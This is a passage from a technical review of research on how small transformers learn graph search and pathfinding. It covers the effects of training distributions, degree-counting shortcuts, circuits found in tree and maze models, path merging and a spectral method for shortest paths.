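The naive model got 99% of new naive graphs right, but its accuracy on balanced graphs fell from 93% at lookahead 4 to 26% at lookahead 5. Accuracy later rose to about 50% because guessing became easier, not because the model searched better. As branches get longer, fewer fit in a graph. From lookahead 14, only two full-length branches fit into 41 vertices, so a guess is right about half the time. A test on graphs from the training distribution would have missed this failure, because those graphs almost never need a lookahead of 5.

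The star model solved path-star graphs perfectly and did well on balanced graphs, but got only 65% of naive graphs right. Testing it only on path-star graphs would not have revealed this weakness. The branches of a path-star graph never merge, so the model's training data had no vertices with several incoming edges.

The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was still accurate at 13 and 14, but its accuracy then fell quickly and was close to chance from 17. The full balanced model shows that six layers are enough for longer searches. Saparov and colleagues found that these models join shorter stretches of path into longer ones but often don't join the longest stretches available. Lookaheads of up to 12 don't require joining the longest stretches, so this model could do well in training without using its full range.

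Each column describes a single trained model, so small differences between the numbers may not mean much. But the difference between the naive and balanced models is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

### How examples that are too hard encourage a shortcut

The naive model was trained on too few hard examples. Ye and colleagues show that examples too hard for a model to solve can also do harm. In their work on connectivity, they call the 3^L-edge limit of their simplified L-layer transformer its capacity.

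Their explanation starts from the fact that renumbering the vertices shouldn't change the answer. They prove that a layer with nonnegative weights has this property only if its weight matrix consists of blocks of the form aI + bJ, where a and b are numbers, I is the identity matrix, and J is a matrix of ones. Although nothing in training forced the weights into this form, trained models came close to it.

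The two parts do different things. If A is the adjacency matrix with ones on its diagonal, a block that compares the vertices' lists of neighbours computes

A(aI + bJ)Aᵀ = aA² + b·ddᵀ

where d is a column listing each vertex's degree, the number of neighbours it has (counting itself). For vertices i and j, the first term is a times the number of neighbours they share. It is positive only if a path joins them, and further layers extend it to longer paths. Ye and colleagues call this the algorithmic channel. The second term is b times dᵢdⱼ, which is large whenever both vertices have many neighbours, whether or not any path joins them. This is the heuristic channel, which in effect counts degrees.

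Degree counting works fairly well on random graphs, because vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component. Training strengthens both channels at first, but whether the heuristic channel survives depends on the training graphs. Suppose a two-layer model, with a capacity of 9, is given two connected vertices 12 edges apart. The algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero, so the model can lower the loss only by increasing b, the weight of the heuristic channel. When two vertices are not connected, the heuristic channel wrongly gives them a positive score, and the loss pushes b down. If nearly all the training graphs are within capacity, the downward push is stronger and b goes to zero. If many connected graphs are beyond capacity, the heuristic channel survives.

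The two-chain test described earlier shows how the shortcut fails. The standard two-layer transformer was nearly perfect on random 20-vertex graphs with an 8% chance of an edge between any two vertices, but it scored close to zero on two separate ten-vertex chains. In each chain, the eight inner vertices have two neighbours and the two end vertices have one. The product dᵢdⱼ is therefore the same for any two inner vertices, whether or not they are in the same chain. The degree term can't separate the chains, and any other signal in the model would have to outweigh it.

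Ye and colleagues counted a graph as correct only if the model got every pair right. By that standard, the model also failed on a graph made of two separate groups of ten vertices, with every vertex joined to all the others in its group. The high degrees in this graph make the shortcut's false signal even stronger. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not fix either failure.

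Ye and colleagues got the same two-layer transformer to generalise to the two chains and to the two dense groups by training it only on random graphs of diameter 9 or less. In a simplified one-layer model, training only on graphs within the model's capacity of 3 raised the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights to nearly 100%.

Restricting the diameter of the training graphs too much also hurts. One-layer models trained only on graphs of diameter 2 or less solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, while those trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with both. A limit of 3, equal to the model's capacity, worked best. A few harder graphs did no damage, and models still solved the two-chain test perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel held more than about 90% of the squared weights.

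The theory behind this account assumes nonnegative weights, the symmetric form above and a modified loss function. The advice also worked for a standard transformer, outside those assumptions, but only on small undirected graphs. Following the advice requires knowing the model's capacity and the difficulty of each example, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Objective, data or architecture?

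These researchers agree that a high score on familiar problems is weak evidence of search, and none of them thinks that transformers are unable to represent the solution. They disagree about what stops training from finding that solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the training objective. Their best evidence is that Mamba fails too and that changing the target can make the same transformer succeed. But Frydenlund got masked transformers to learn small versions of the task with ordinary teacher forcing, and training failed on the version where the answer is a single vertex, even though the model had nothing to copy. The objective can therefore cause this failure only in combination with a particular kind of data.

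According to Frydenlund, the data lacked easier versions of the task. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues, who varied the length of the arms, could train a model on path-star graphs to 100% accuracy. But their models had several other advantages, including no causal mask and far more training examples than Bachmann and Nagarajan used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length. Frydenlund considers it an open question why the easier versions are necessary. One clue comes from parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, which is very hard for transformers to learn. Hu and colleagues give a construction that turns parity into a path-star problem that asks only for the first vertex.

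Ye and colleagues blame a mismatch between the data and the model's depth. This does not explain the path-star failure, since the arms were short enough for the models' layers. The questions about each of Ye and colleagues' random graphs cover pairs at many distances, including easy cases, so their explanation is consistent with Frydenlund's account. It is also consistent with the success of balanced training. If reach doubles at each layer, six layers cover 64 edges, well above the maximum lookahead of 20.

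The experiments suggest that a transformer is more likely to learn search when its training problems range from one step to the longest search it can perform, with few longer problems and no easy clue to the answer. Architecture also matters, because the number of layers limits the length of that search and the causal mask makes shuffled edges harder to join.

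## How does a trained transformer find a path in a tree?

Brinkmann and colleagues found a circuit in a small transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. The circuit starts at the goal and moves towards the root, one edge per layer. When the path is too long for this circuit, the model joins partial chains built elsewhere in the prompt or uses a heuristic.

### Why a tree is easy to search backwards

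Working backwards from the goal is as simple in any directed tree as in a path-star graph, because every vertex except the root has exactly one parent. The search never has to choose between branches, whereas a search from the root must choose one wherever a vertex has several children.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats finding the path from root to goal as harder than finding the path from goal to root, because a model has to find the goal-to-root path first and then reverse it. The paper proves that one-layer transformers can learn both tasks if they write out the steps. A model that doesn't write out the steps has to do the backward search inside its layers.

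This advantage disappears in a general graph, where a vertex can have several incoming edges, so a backward search can branch too. The model that Saparov and colleagues trained on such graphs also appears to work backwards from the goal, but by path merging rather than by climbing a single chain.

### The model and its training

Brinkmann and colleagues generated random binary trees of 16 vertices, in which each vertex has at most two children, and picked a random leaf (a vertex with no children) as the goal. The prompt lists the 15 edges, then the goal and the root. Each vertex has two tokens, one for when it begins an edge and one for when it ends one, so the token alone identifies which end of the edge the vertex is on.

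The model has six layers with one attention head each, and a causal mask. After training on 150,000 trees with their edges in shuffled order, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees by the formula Brinkmann and colleagues use.

Path-star graphs are also trees, but transformers with a causal mask failed to learn the standard path-star task. One likely reason for the difference is that random trees include the easier problems that Frydenlund found missing from path-star training. Some goals are only one or two edges from the root, and each fork on a long path requires a shorter search than the one before. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

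### Gathering edges and climbing from the goal

For every edge A → B, the first layer copies A to the position of B, so that one position holds both ends of the edge. It also copies the goal to the final position of the prompt, where the model will make its prediction.

The evidence for this stage is correlational. The probe described earlier recovered an edge from the position of B with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. A similar probe for the goal at the final position rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The head's weights also fit the account, since they direct attention from the end of each edge to the token just before it. No intervention tests the edge-gathering step on its own, although the later layers could not find a vertex's parent without it.

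Each head in the following layers moves one step up the tree. It finds the edge that ends at the vertex reached so far and copies that edge's starting vertex to the final position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads.

Suppose a tree has the edges R → A, R → X, A → B, A → D, B → C, C → G and X → Y, with root R and goal G. The table shows what happens at the final position during one forward pass.

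| Layer | What the attention head does | Vertices collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies the goal | G |
| 2 | finds C → G and copies C | G, C |
| 3 | finds B → C and copies B | G, C, B |
| 4 | finds A → B and copies A | G, C, B, A |
| 5 | finds R → A and copies R | G, C, B, A, R |
| 6 | stops climbing | G, C, B, A, R |

The chain has now reached R, and the vertex just below R is A, so the model writes A. The next forward pass starts from G again but has to climb only as far as A, and the model writes B instead of the dead end D. With L layers, the model can climb L − 1 edges, which is five here.

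The attention patterns match this description, because each head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The weights of the layer 2 head confirm that it matches the goal with the edge that ends at it. Brinkmann and colleagues could not interpret the later heads' weights in the same way, because the MLPs between layers alter those heads' inputs.

The causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching that tests a specific claim about what an activation means. According to the proposed circuit, the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that shared this vertex but differed elsewhere, and copied the head's output from one tree to the other. If the output contains only the identity of that vertex, the swap should do no harm. They measured the result as

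score = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 1 means that the swap did no damage, and 0 means that the model did no better than uniform guessing.

For paths of up to five edges, every head scored close to 1. This is strong evidence for the predicted behavior, because the swap changed nearly everything about the tree except the vertex that the head was expected to output. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as predicted, but swapping the output of either of the last two heads made the model assign high probability to a wrong answer. Those two heads must therefore do something other than climb the tree on these paths.

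### Running partial chains in parallel

A tree of 16 vertices can contain paths much longer than five edges. To handle them, the model also climbs from other vertices at the same time. It stores the resulting partial chains at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas and the starting vertices of edges it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens.

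Suppose the path is R → A → B → C → D → E → F → G. After four layers, the final position holds G, F, E and D, and a register token that started at D holds D, C, B and A. Because both chains include D, the last layers can join them and determine that A leads to G. The joined chain covers six edges, although each position climbed only three. Brinkmann and colleagues call this step path merging, but Saparov and colleagues use that name for a different mechanism.

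The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask keeps information about the goal from reaching them. Each register instead tends to start its chain from a vertex with a particular label. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 usually started from the vertex labelled 6. It started from another if vertex 6 had not yet appeared in the prompt or was a leaf, because registers look up tokens that begin an edge, and a leaf never does. This tendency comes from a match between the embeddings of the register's position and the vertex's label. Labels are random, so a register's usual starting vertex can be anywhere in the tree, and its chain may not help in finding the path to the goal.

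Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to infer which chain each register should hold, then checked this by training a probe to read that chain from the register's activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.93.

To test whether the model uses these chains, they replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree, at forks where the model had to choose between children. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and almost none at five. Beyond that, it clearly changed the difference between the logits for the right and wrong steps. The account predicts this pattern because the final position can handle the shorter paths alone. But the replacement overwrites everything at those positions, so the argument that the partial chains themselves matter also relies on the probe.

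### Guessing when the chains fall short

The model kept some of its ability on long paths even with the registers patched. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute part of this remaining ability to a shortcut in the last two layers, which favours children of the current vertex that have children of their own.

The two heads attend to every edge except those that begin at the current vertex. Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its starting vertex and lowers that of its end vertex. In the seven-edge tree above, suppose the model has reached A and must choose between B and D. The heads ignore A → B and A → D, so neither B's logit nor D's is lowered. The edge B → C raises B's logit, but D has no children, so its logit stays the same. For C, the increase from C → G roughly cancels the decrease from B → C. Vertices already on the path get a further decrease, which makes the model less likely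 to go back. B therefore ends up with the highest logit.

At R the same rule favours A over X, but only because A has two children and X has one, so it would favour A even if the goal were Y. The shortcut works best on long paths, which leave few vertices for side branches. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 vertices, so a wrong branch is often a single leaf.

Probes support this account of the last two layers. The F1 score for identifying the current vertex's children was zero after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, and the score for identifying leaves changed similarly. Brinkmann and colleagues also used the heads' weights to calculate each edge's effect on the logits. They did not ablate the shortcut on its own, so its contribution to accuracy is unknown.

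### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Nobody can yet say how much of the 99.7% comes from each mechanism. The sixth head stops climbing once the chain has reached the current vertex, but Brinkmann and colleagues don't identify what detects the arrival. They also don't trace how the last layers detect that two chains overlap or select the next step from the vertices collected.

The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model trained on shuffled lists. The order matters because the causal mask lets a register climb only along edges that come before it in the prompt. In a leaves-to-root list, the edges above any vertex come after the edge that leads to it. The registers that Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate are all near the end of the edge list, where most of the tree is already visible. They did not study other orders in detail,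 but their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms with different registers.

It is also unclear why training produced this algorithm, since climbing one edge per layer is the slowest of the schemes discussed earlier. Partial chains and guesses may have lowered the loss so much that a faster scheme would have improved it little. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers generally tend to learn highly parallel search strategies, but a single trained model is weak evidence for that. They also cite work showing that small changes in training settings or starting weights can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different algorithm.

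### Transformers that solve mazes

The closest comparison is with transformers that solve mazes on a small grid. The prompt lists pairs of connected cells, then the start and the target, and the model writes the route cell by cell. Most of these mazes have no loops, so they are trees. But the connections run both ways, and the prompt doesn't mark any cell as the parent of another. Working backwards from the target therefore also leads to forks, so the climbing rule that solves directed trees would not be enough.

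The main model in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters. On new 6 × 6 mazes with forks, it produced exactly the right route 82.4% of the time. Its routes ended at the target in 99.2% of mazes, but only 84.0% obeyed the walls, so at least 15% reached the target through an illegal move. Choosing the first step was harder than following the route, with 86.7% accuracy on the first step and 98.0% on a random cell along the route.

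Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to read every wall of the maze from the single token that marks the start of the answer. The probes worked best at layer 2 and could reconstruct much of the maze, although outer walls inflate their average accuracy because a probe can always answer "wall" there. During training, the internal map became clearer at about the time performance improved most sharply. But some of their other models did well without a map that linear probes could read, so this timing does not show that the map caused the improvement.

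In a smaller model trained on mazes without forks, they also found an attention head that attends mainly to the cells connected to the current one. Such a head could keep a route from passing through walls, but it would not be enough for the model to choose the right turn at a fork. They did not ablate the head, and a later version of the work, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), calls the evidence for such heads preliminary.

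### Editing the map

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use their maps. They studied two models, Stan and Terry, which each have six layers and about 19 million parameters and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. The models differ mainly in how they represent a token's place in the prompt. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode positions by rotating the queries and keys.

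The first layer of both models works much as it does in the tree model. A semicolon follows each connection in the prompt, and some first-layer heads (all four in Terry, three of eight in Stan) copy the two connected cells to the semicolon's position. Stan's heads divide the cells into two groups, like the colours of a chessboard. Neighbouring cells are always in opposite groups, so every connection has one cell from each.

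To find how the activations represent each connection, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Terry represents each connection with one feature, while Stan combines a feature specific to the connection with another that appears at semicolons in general. Spies and colleagues think Stan's use of two features may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed, since an edit along one direction would disturb both features. Patching the first-layer heads also changed the expected features, which links the map to the heads that build it.

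They then edited the map without changing the prompt. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model wrote the correct route for the altered maze. Inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction without any edit did not change the model's behaviour, so the reconstruction itself did not cause the new routes.

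Edits that added connections were generally more effective than edits that removed them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never worked. The removal result is weak evidence about Stan's map, because those tests used prompts with more connections than Stan had seen in training, and Stan failed on such prompts even without an edit. The additions are more informative because they show that Stan could use a connection added to its activations even when listing that connection in the prompt would have made the prompt too long for Stan to handle.

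Spies and colleagues therefore show that the map affects the route, at least in part, but not how the model computes a route from it. Opening a wall should change the output of any method that reads the map, including forward and backward search. The causal scrubbing of the tree model is more specific because it tests the intermediate vertices that one algorithm should produce at each layer. An equivalent experiment on mazes would have to find partial routes in the later layers and change them while leaving the map intact.

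A transformer may also navigate without planning a route. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies a transformer that learns to reach goals in mazes from experience stored in its context. If the model plans through the places on the way to the goal, it should need its memories of them, so one test blocked attention from the current decision to those memories. Neither this test nor others gave evidence of path planning, even though the model had reached the goal in every case examined.

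## How does a trained transformer search a general graph?

In a general directed graph, a vertex can have several parents, so climbing from the goal is not enough. Saparov and colleagues argue that their model handles such graphs by path merging. The vector for each vertex holds a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer joins these sets into larger ones. The model does this for every vertex at once, including those irrelevant to the route.

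### How the reachable sets grow

Suppose a graph has the edges S → A, A → B, B → C, C → G, S → X, X → Y, Y → Z and W → B, with start S and goal G. The right first step is A, because X leads to a dead end at Z. B has two parents, A and W, so a model that followed edges backward from G one vertex at a time would have to choose between them.

Each vertex's position starts with a set containing only that vertex, and the first layer adds the vertices one edge away. In every later layer, the position attends to the farthest vertices it has reached so far and merges their sets into its own.

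| Vertex | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S, A, X | S, A, X, B, Y | S, A, X, B, Y, C, G, Z |
| A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, G |
| B | B, C | B, C, G | B, C, G |
| C | C, G | C, G | C, G |
| W | W, B | W, B, C | W, B, C, G |
| X | X, Y | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Y | Y, Z | Y, Z | Y, Z |

For example, the set for S already includes B and Y at the start of layer 3. In that layer, the model copies {B, C, G} from B and {Y, Z} from Y into the set for S, extending its reach from two edges to four. The set for A now contains G and the set for X doesn't, so a model that compares the two can choose A. The first layer only joins the two ends of each edge, so six layers could cover up to 32 edges.

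The table simplifies the real model by giving each vertex one position and letting it copy from several others at once. In the prompt, a vertex appears once for every edge it belongs to, and these positions can hold different sets.

The sets could also run backwards, with each position listing the vertices that can reach its own. G would then hold {C, G} after one layer, {B, C, G} after two and {S, A, W, B, C, G} after three. Of the two children of S, only A is in the last set. W is also in it, but this does no harm because no edge leads from S to W. Saparov and colleagues allow for either direction.

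They also distinguish two ways for a head to find the right position to copy from. In token matching, the sets at the two positions share a vertex, as when the sets at S and B both contain B. In position-based matching, the head attends to a vertex one step beyond a vertex in the set. This is probably possible because the two ends of an edge are side by side in the prompt.

### Recovering the circuit from one input

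To see whether a trained model works this way, Saparov and colleagues developed a five-step method that reconstructs the model's computation for one input at a time. Its basic unit is the attention operation, in which one position copies from another at a particular layer.

1. Run the model on the input and record its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, change each of the final position's attention weights, once to zero and once to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the predicted token by more than a threshold α, mark the operation as important.
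3. Change the attention weights in the earlier layers in the same way. Mark an operation as important if it lowers the logit by more than α, or if it shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √d/κ₁, where d is the model's width.
4. For each important operation, change one feature of the input, either by replacing a vertex label with an unused one or by setting a position's embedding to zero. Recompute the match between the query and the key. If the match changes by more than √d/κ₂ in the expected direction, the operation depends on that feature.
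5. Starting from the input, keep each operation whose features earlier operations could have delivered to the two positions involved. Then discard every operation that has no path of kept operations to the output.

Raising a weight in steps 2 and 3 catches a pattern that Saparov and colleagues found in some layers. In this pattern, a position attends strongly to every token except one, and that exception carries the information.

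Step 4 changes the query and the key separately to show which of the two positions holds the feature. In the example above, S copies from B in layer 3. If the experimenter relabels B and recomputes only the query at S, the new query no longer matches the old key at B. The position of S must therefore hold information about B that the head uses to decide where to attend. The attention patterns of earlier layers stay frozen during this test, so the change cannot reroute information before it reaches the layer being tested.

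### The thresholds and the cost

The thresholds set how large an effect must be to count. Raising κ₁ or κ₂ lowers the corresponding threshold. If a threshold is too high, the method misses real steps, and the chain from input to output breaks. A low threshold in step 4 can also break the chain, because each operation then depends on more features, and step 5 rejects any operation that has a feature it can't trace. Saparov and colleagues used α = 0.4, κ₁ = 20 and κ₂ = 10. When no last-layer operation passed the threshold, they kept those with the largest effect.

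The paper's formula gives the number of forward passes the method takes as L·n²·m·F, where L is the number of layers, n the length of the input, m the number of inputs and F the number of features to change. With six layers, 128 tokens and 169 features (one for each of 41 labels and one for each of 128 positions), that is about 17 million passes per input. The true number may be lower, since step 4 examines only the important operations.

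This is feasible for a tiny model but not for a large one. A prompt ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs of positions, as well as more features to test. Large language models also have many heads per layer, each with its own attention weights, and every forward pass takes far more compute.

### What the method found

Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted an input as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges carried each vertex on the start-to-goal path from its own position in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

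Path merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs at every lookahead for the model trained on the full balanced distribution. For a model with random weights, it explained 5% of naive graphs, 5% of graphs with a lookahead of 1 and none of the rest. The method therefore doesn't find merges in just any network.

The other two models are more revealing because their accuracy falls on longer searches. The table compares the share of inputs explained with accuracy for each model. The two figures come from separate samples, and each explained share comes from only 100 inputs, so differences of a few points mean little.

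| Test graphs | Balanced: explained / accuracy | Balanced, L ≤ 12: explained / accuracy | Naive: explained / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| L = 1 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| L = 5 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.26 |
| L = 10 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| L = 15 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
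| L = 19 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.52 |

At a lookahead of 5, path merging explained 88% of inputs for the naive model, but the model answered only 26% correctly. It must therefore have merged paths and still given the wrong answer in at least about 60% of all problems. For the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, path merging explained 84% of inputs at a lookahead of 19, but accuracy was no better than guessing between two branches.

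A high explained share is therefore weak evidence that merging produces the answer. The criterion requires the vertices on the path to reach the final position, but it doesn't test how the model uses them to choose the first step. Either that last stage fails on these graphs, or the criterion counts merges that contribute little to the answer.

The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 solved every problem with a lookahead of 1, but path merging explained only 76% of them. The model may use another method for some of the easiest problems, or the thresholds may have excluded some merges.

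### Merges that fall short

Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the earlier example, S makes a maximal merge in layer 3 when it copies {B, C, G} from B. If S instead copied from a position where B held only {B, C}, it would reach C but not G.

On balanced graphs, 69% to 86% of the full balanced model's merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead. The range was 65% to 80% for the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, and 15% to 63% for the naive model.

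Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 stops generalising soon after 14. If every merge were maximal, the model's reach would grow from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so five of its six layers would be enough for every training problem. A reach that grew as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 14 would also solve every training problem but fail on longer searches.

This explanation fits where the accuracy falls, but the measurements only partly support it. At lookaheads of 17 to 19, where the model was guessing, 78% to 80% of its merges were maximal, about the same share as on the graphs it solved and only 4 to 8 percentage points lower than for the full balanced model. A few short merges may matter most without changing the average much, but Saparov and colleagues didn't single those out or lengthen them to see whether accuracy recovered.

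The naive model fits the explanation better. Its share of maximal merges fell from 47% at a lookahead of 4 to 23% at a lookahead of 5, where its accuracy also collapsed. At a lookahead of 1, the model was 99% accurate even though only 18% of its merges were maximal, but those problems don't need a long reach.

### How strong is the case for path merging?

The test assumes a particular algorithm, although the reconstruction does not. Saparov and colleagues classified operations as merges or as copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. A result of 98% therefore means that merging was present in 98% of inputs, but it doesn't show what else the model was doing. They acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may run alongside merging on some examples.

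The untrained model is a limited control for the same reason. It shows that the method rejects random weights, but not that it can distinguish path merging from another learned algorithm. The tree model would be a better control because a different method has already identified much of its circuit.

Another weakness is that step 4 tests which features affect where a head attends, not what the head copies. The method infers the contents of the reachable sets by assuming that the features an operation depends on are present at the receiving position afterwards. Patching could test the contents directly, by replacing the vector for B with one from a graph where B doesn't lead to G and checking whether the model stops choosing A. Causal scrubbing of the tree model tested the contents of its activations in roughly this way.

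The method also changes one attention weight at a time. If two operations carry the same information, removing either may have no effect, so the method could miss both.

Saparov and colleagues chose an architecture that makes this analysis easier. The models they analyzed this way have a single head per layer and no causal mask. The embeddings are one-hot, so every vertex label and every position has its own entry in the input vector. Saparov and colleagues did not report a reconstruction for their masked models, so whether those models merge paths is unknown.

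Path merging is at least feasible for a transformer. Ma and Sojoudi constructed look-ahead layers that also double the reach of stored vertex lists and use unmasked attention. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist. The reconstruction suggests that training can find weights that do something similar, though less efficiently.

### Why did the tree model climb instead?

Both six-layer models work on several parts of the graph in parallel and store partial paths at positions other than the last. The model of Brinkmann and colleagues extends each chain by one edge per layer and joins chains only near the end, whereas the path-merging model joins sets at every layer.

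One possible explanation is the structure of the graphs. A single chain is enough in a tree, but it would often miss the route in a graph where vertices have several parents, whereas a set can keep all the possibilities.

The length of the training problems probably matters too. Many of the tree model's decisions require searching no more than five edges, which climbing can do. The balanced graphs often require much longer searches, so a model that only climbed would have to guess on most of them, and its loss would stay high until it learned a faster method.

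The causal mask is a third candidate. It keeps many positions from collecting complete sets, but the final position can attend to the whole prompt, so it is a natural place to run the main search. This would favour a single chain that starts there.

Saparov and colleagues also generated thousands of times as many training examples and used one token per vertex instead of two. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, these explanations are only plausible. Training both architectures on both kinds of graph would separate the effect of the graphs from that of the architecture.

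### A spectral method for shortest paths

Another small transformer appears to find paths without following edges layer by layer. In *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025), two-layer transformers with a causal mask learned to output the shortest path between two vertices of a connected, undirected graph. The graphs had 3 to 10 vertices and could contain cycles. The models trained on about a million examples and reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs. One-layer models couldn't learn the task.

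The proposed algorithm gives each edge coordinates so that edges close together in the graph have similar coordinates. The model then moves along the edge at its current vertex whose coordinates are closest to those of an edge at the target.

To obtain such coordinates, Cohen and colleagues use the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. They then compute its normalised Laplacian,

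L̄ = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

where A is the line graph's adjacency matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of its vertices' degrees. Each eigenvector of L̄ assigns one number to every edge of the original graph. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so neighbouring edges tend to get similar numbers. Mathematicians call an eigenvalue decomposition of this kind spectral.

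For five vertices in a row, a – b – c – d – e, the first useful eigenvector gives the four edges the values 1, 0.71, −0.71 and −1. Suppose the current vertex is b and the target is e. The edges at b have the values 1 and 0.71, and the only edge at e has the value −1. The value of b – c is closer to −1, so the next vertex is c.

Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program called Spectral Line Navigation. It found shortest paths with 99.32% accuracy on the same test set, close to the transformer's accuracy. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and they used more for the rest. The match in accuracy is less impressive because they could adjust the number of eigenvectors for each graph.

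Two signs of the algorithm appear inside the models. One is that, in the second layer, one head attends to the edges at the current vertex and another to the edges at the target. In the four-head model, the normalised attention of the head for the current vertex averaged 0.75 on edges at that vertex and 0.03 on other edges, and the head for the target showed a similar contrast. The other sign is that, after the first layer, the distances between the edges' vectors had a 0.92 correlation with the distances between their spectral coordinates.

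Cohen and colleagues got that correlation by relabelling each graph 100 times and averaging the distances, which removes much of the noise from labels and edge order. In use, the model receives only one version of the graph. Any representation of how far apart the edges are would also correlate with spectral coordinates, so the result doesn't show that the model computes eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether changing the edges' vectors changes the route.

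The models' mistakes suggest that they rely on an approximate distance. They failed most often when the graph contained alternative routes only slightly longer than the shortest one, and longer paths were not always harder. During training, the models first learned paths of a single edge, then improved on all longer paths at the same time. A model learning to search one step at a time would more likely have mastered shorter paths before longer ones.

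Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a model would need a width of more than 45 to represent the line graph's Laplacian, because a graph of 10 vertices has up to 45 edges. A width of 64 was enough, but 32 was not. The model of width 32 could learn the task with at most 25 edges per graph, but not with 35. These results fit the spectral account, but they would equally fit any method that stores the whole edge list at one position.

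Such storage could also explain how two layers find paths of up to nine edges. Climbing or doubling would not cover nine edges in two layers, but the main models had a width of 512, which is enough to store every edge of these graphs at one position and let the MLP do much of the computation. The method may therefore work only on very small graphs.

It also suits undirected graphs, where being close to the target is useful information. In a directed graph, a vertex can be next to the target and still have no path to it. Undirected edges are not essential, though, as Cohen and colleagues point to a very similar rule that Khona and colleagues found in models trained on directed graphs without cycles. That rule uses distances between vertices rather than between edges.

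Coordinates of this kind may help only on graphs with certain shapes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on sets of disconnected chains. It suggests this is because a grid fits easily into a low-dimensional space, where a model can read connectivity from the coordinates, while disconnected chains have no such simple layout. Ye and colleagues traced a failure on two separate chains to degree counting instead, so poor results on chains aren't enough to identify a model's method.

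### Merging mixed with memory

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues, 2025) looks for a common mechanism behind several graph tasks in five-layer models based on GPT-2. The researchers trained transcoders, networks that imitate parts of a model using a few active features, and used them to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the output.

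On a path from 4 to 7 through 5, the trace showed the model combining the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7) before it predicted 5. Dai and colleagues call this token merging. In sparser graphs the relevant edges appeared in the first two layers, and in denser ones mainly in the third. This resembles a single step of path merging, found in a different architecture and by a different method. But the first steps of backward chaining would also join two edges, so the traces don't show which of the two the model uses.

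Dai and colleagues' models also memorised edges. Their training graphs all came from one larger graph with fixed labels, whereas the other training sets made memorising edges impossible or useless. When the larger graph had ten vertices, the models learned to find paths in it from the start and goal alone before they learned to use only the edges in the prompt. When it had 50, they sometimes wrote paths using edges from the larger graph that were not in the prompt. A model trained this way can appear to search the prompt's graph while partly recalling edges from training.

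The table compares the algorithms that researchers have proposed for trained models on these tasks.

| Model | Training graphs | Layers and mask | Proposed algorithm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Directed trees, 16 vertices | 6, masked | Climbing from the goal, with extra chains and a shortcut | Causal scrubbing, patching, probes |
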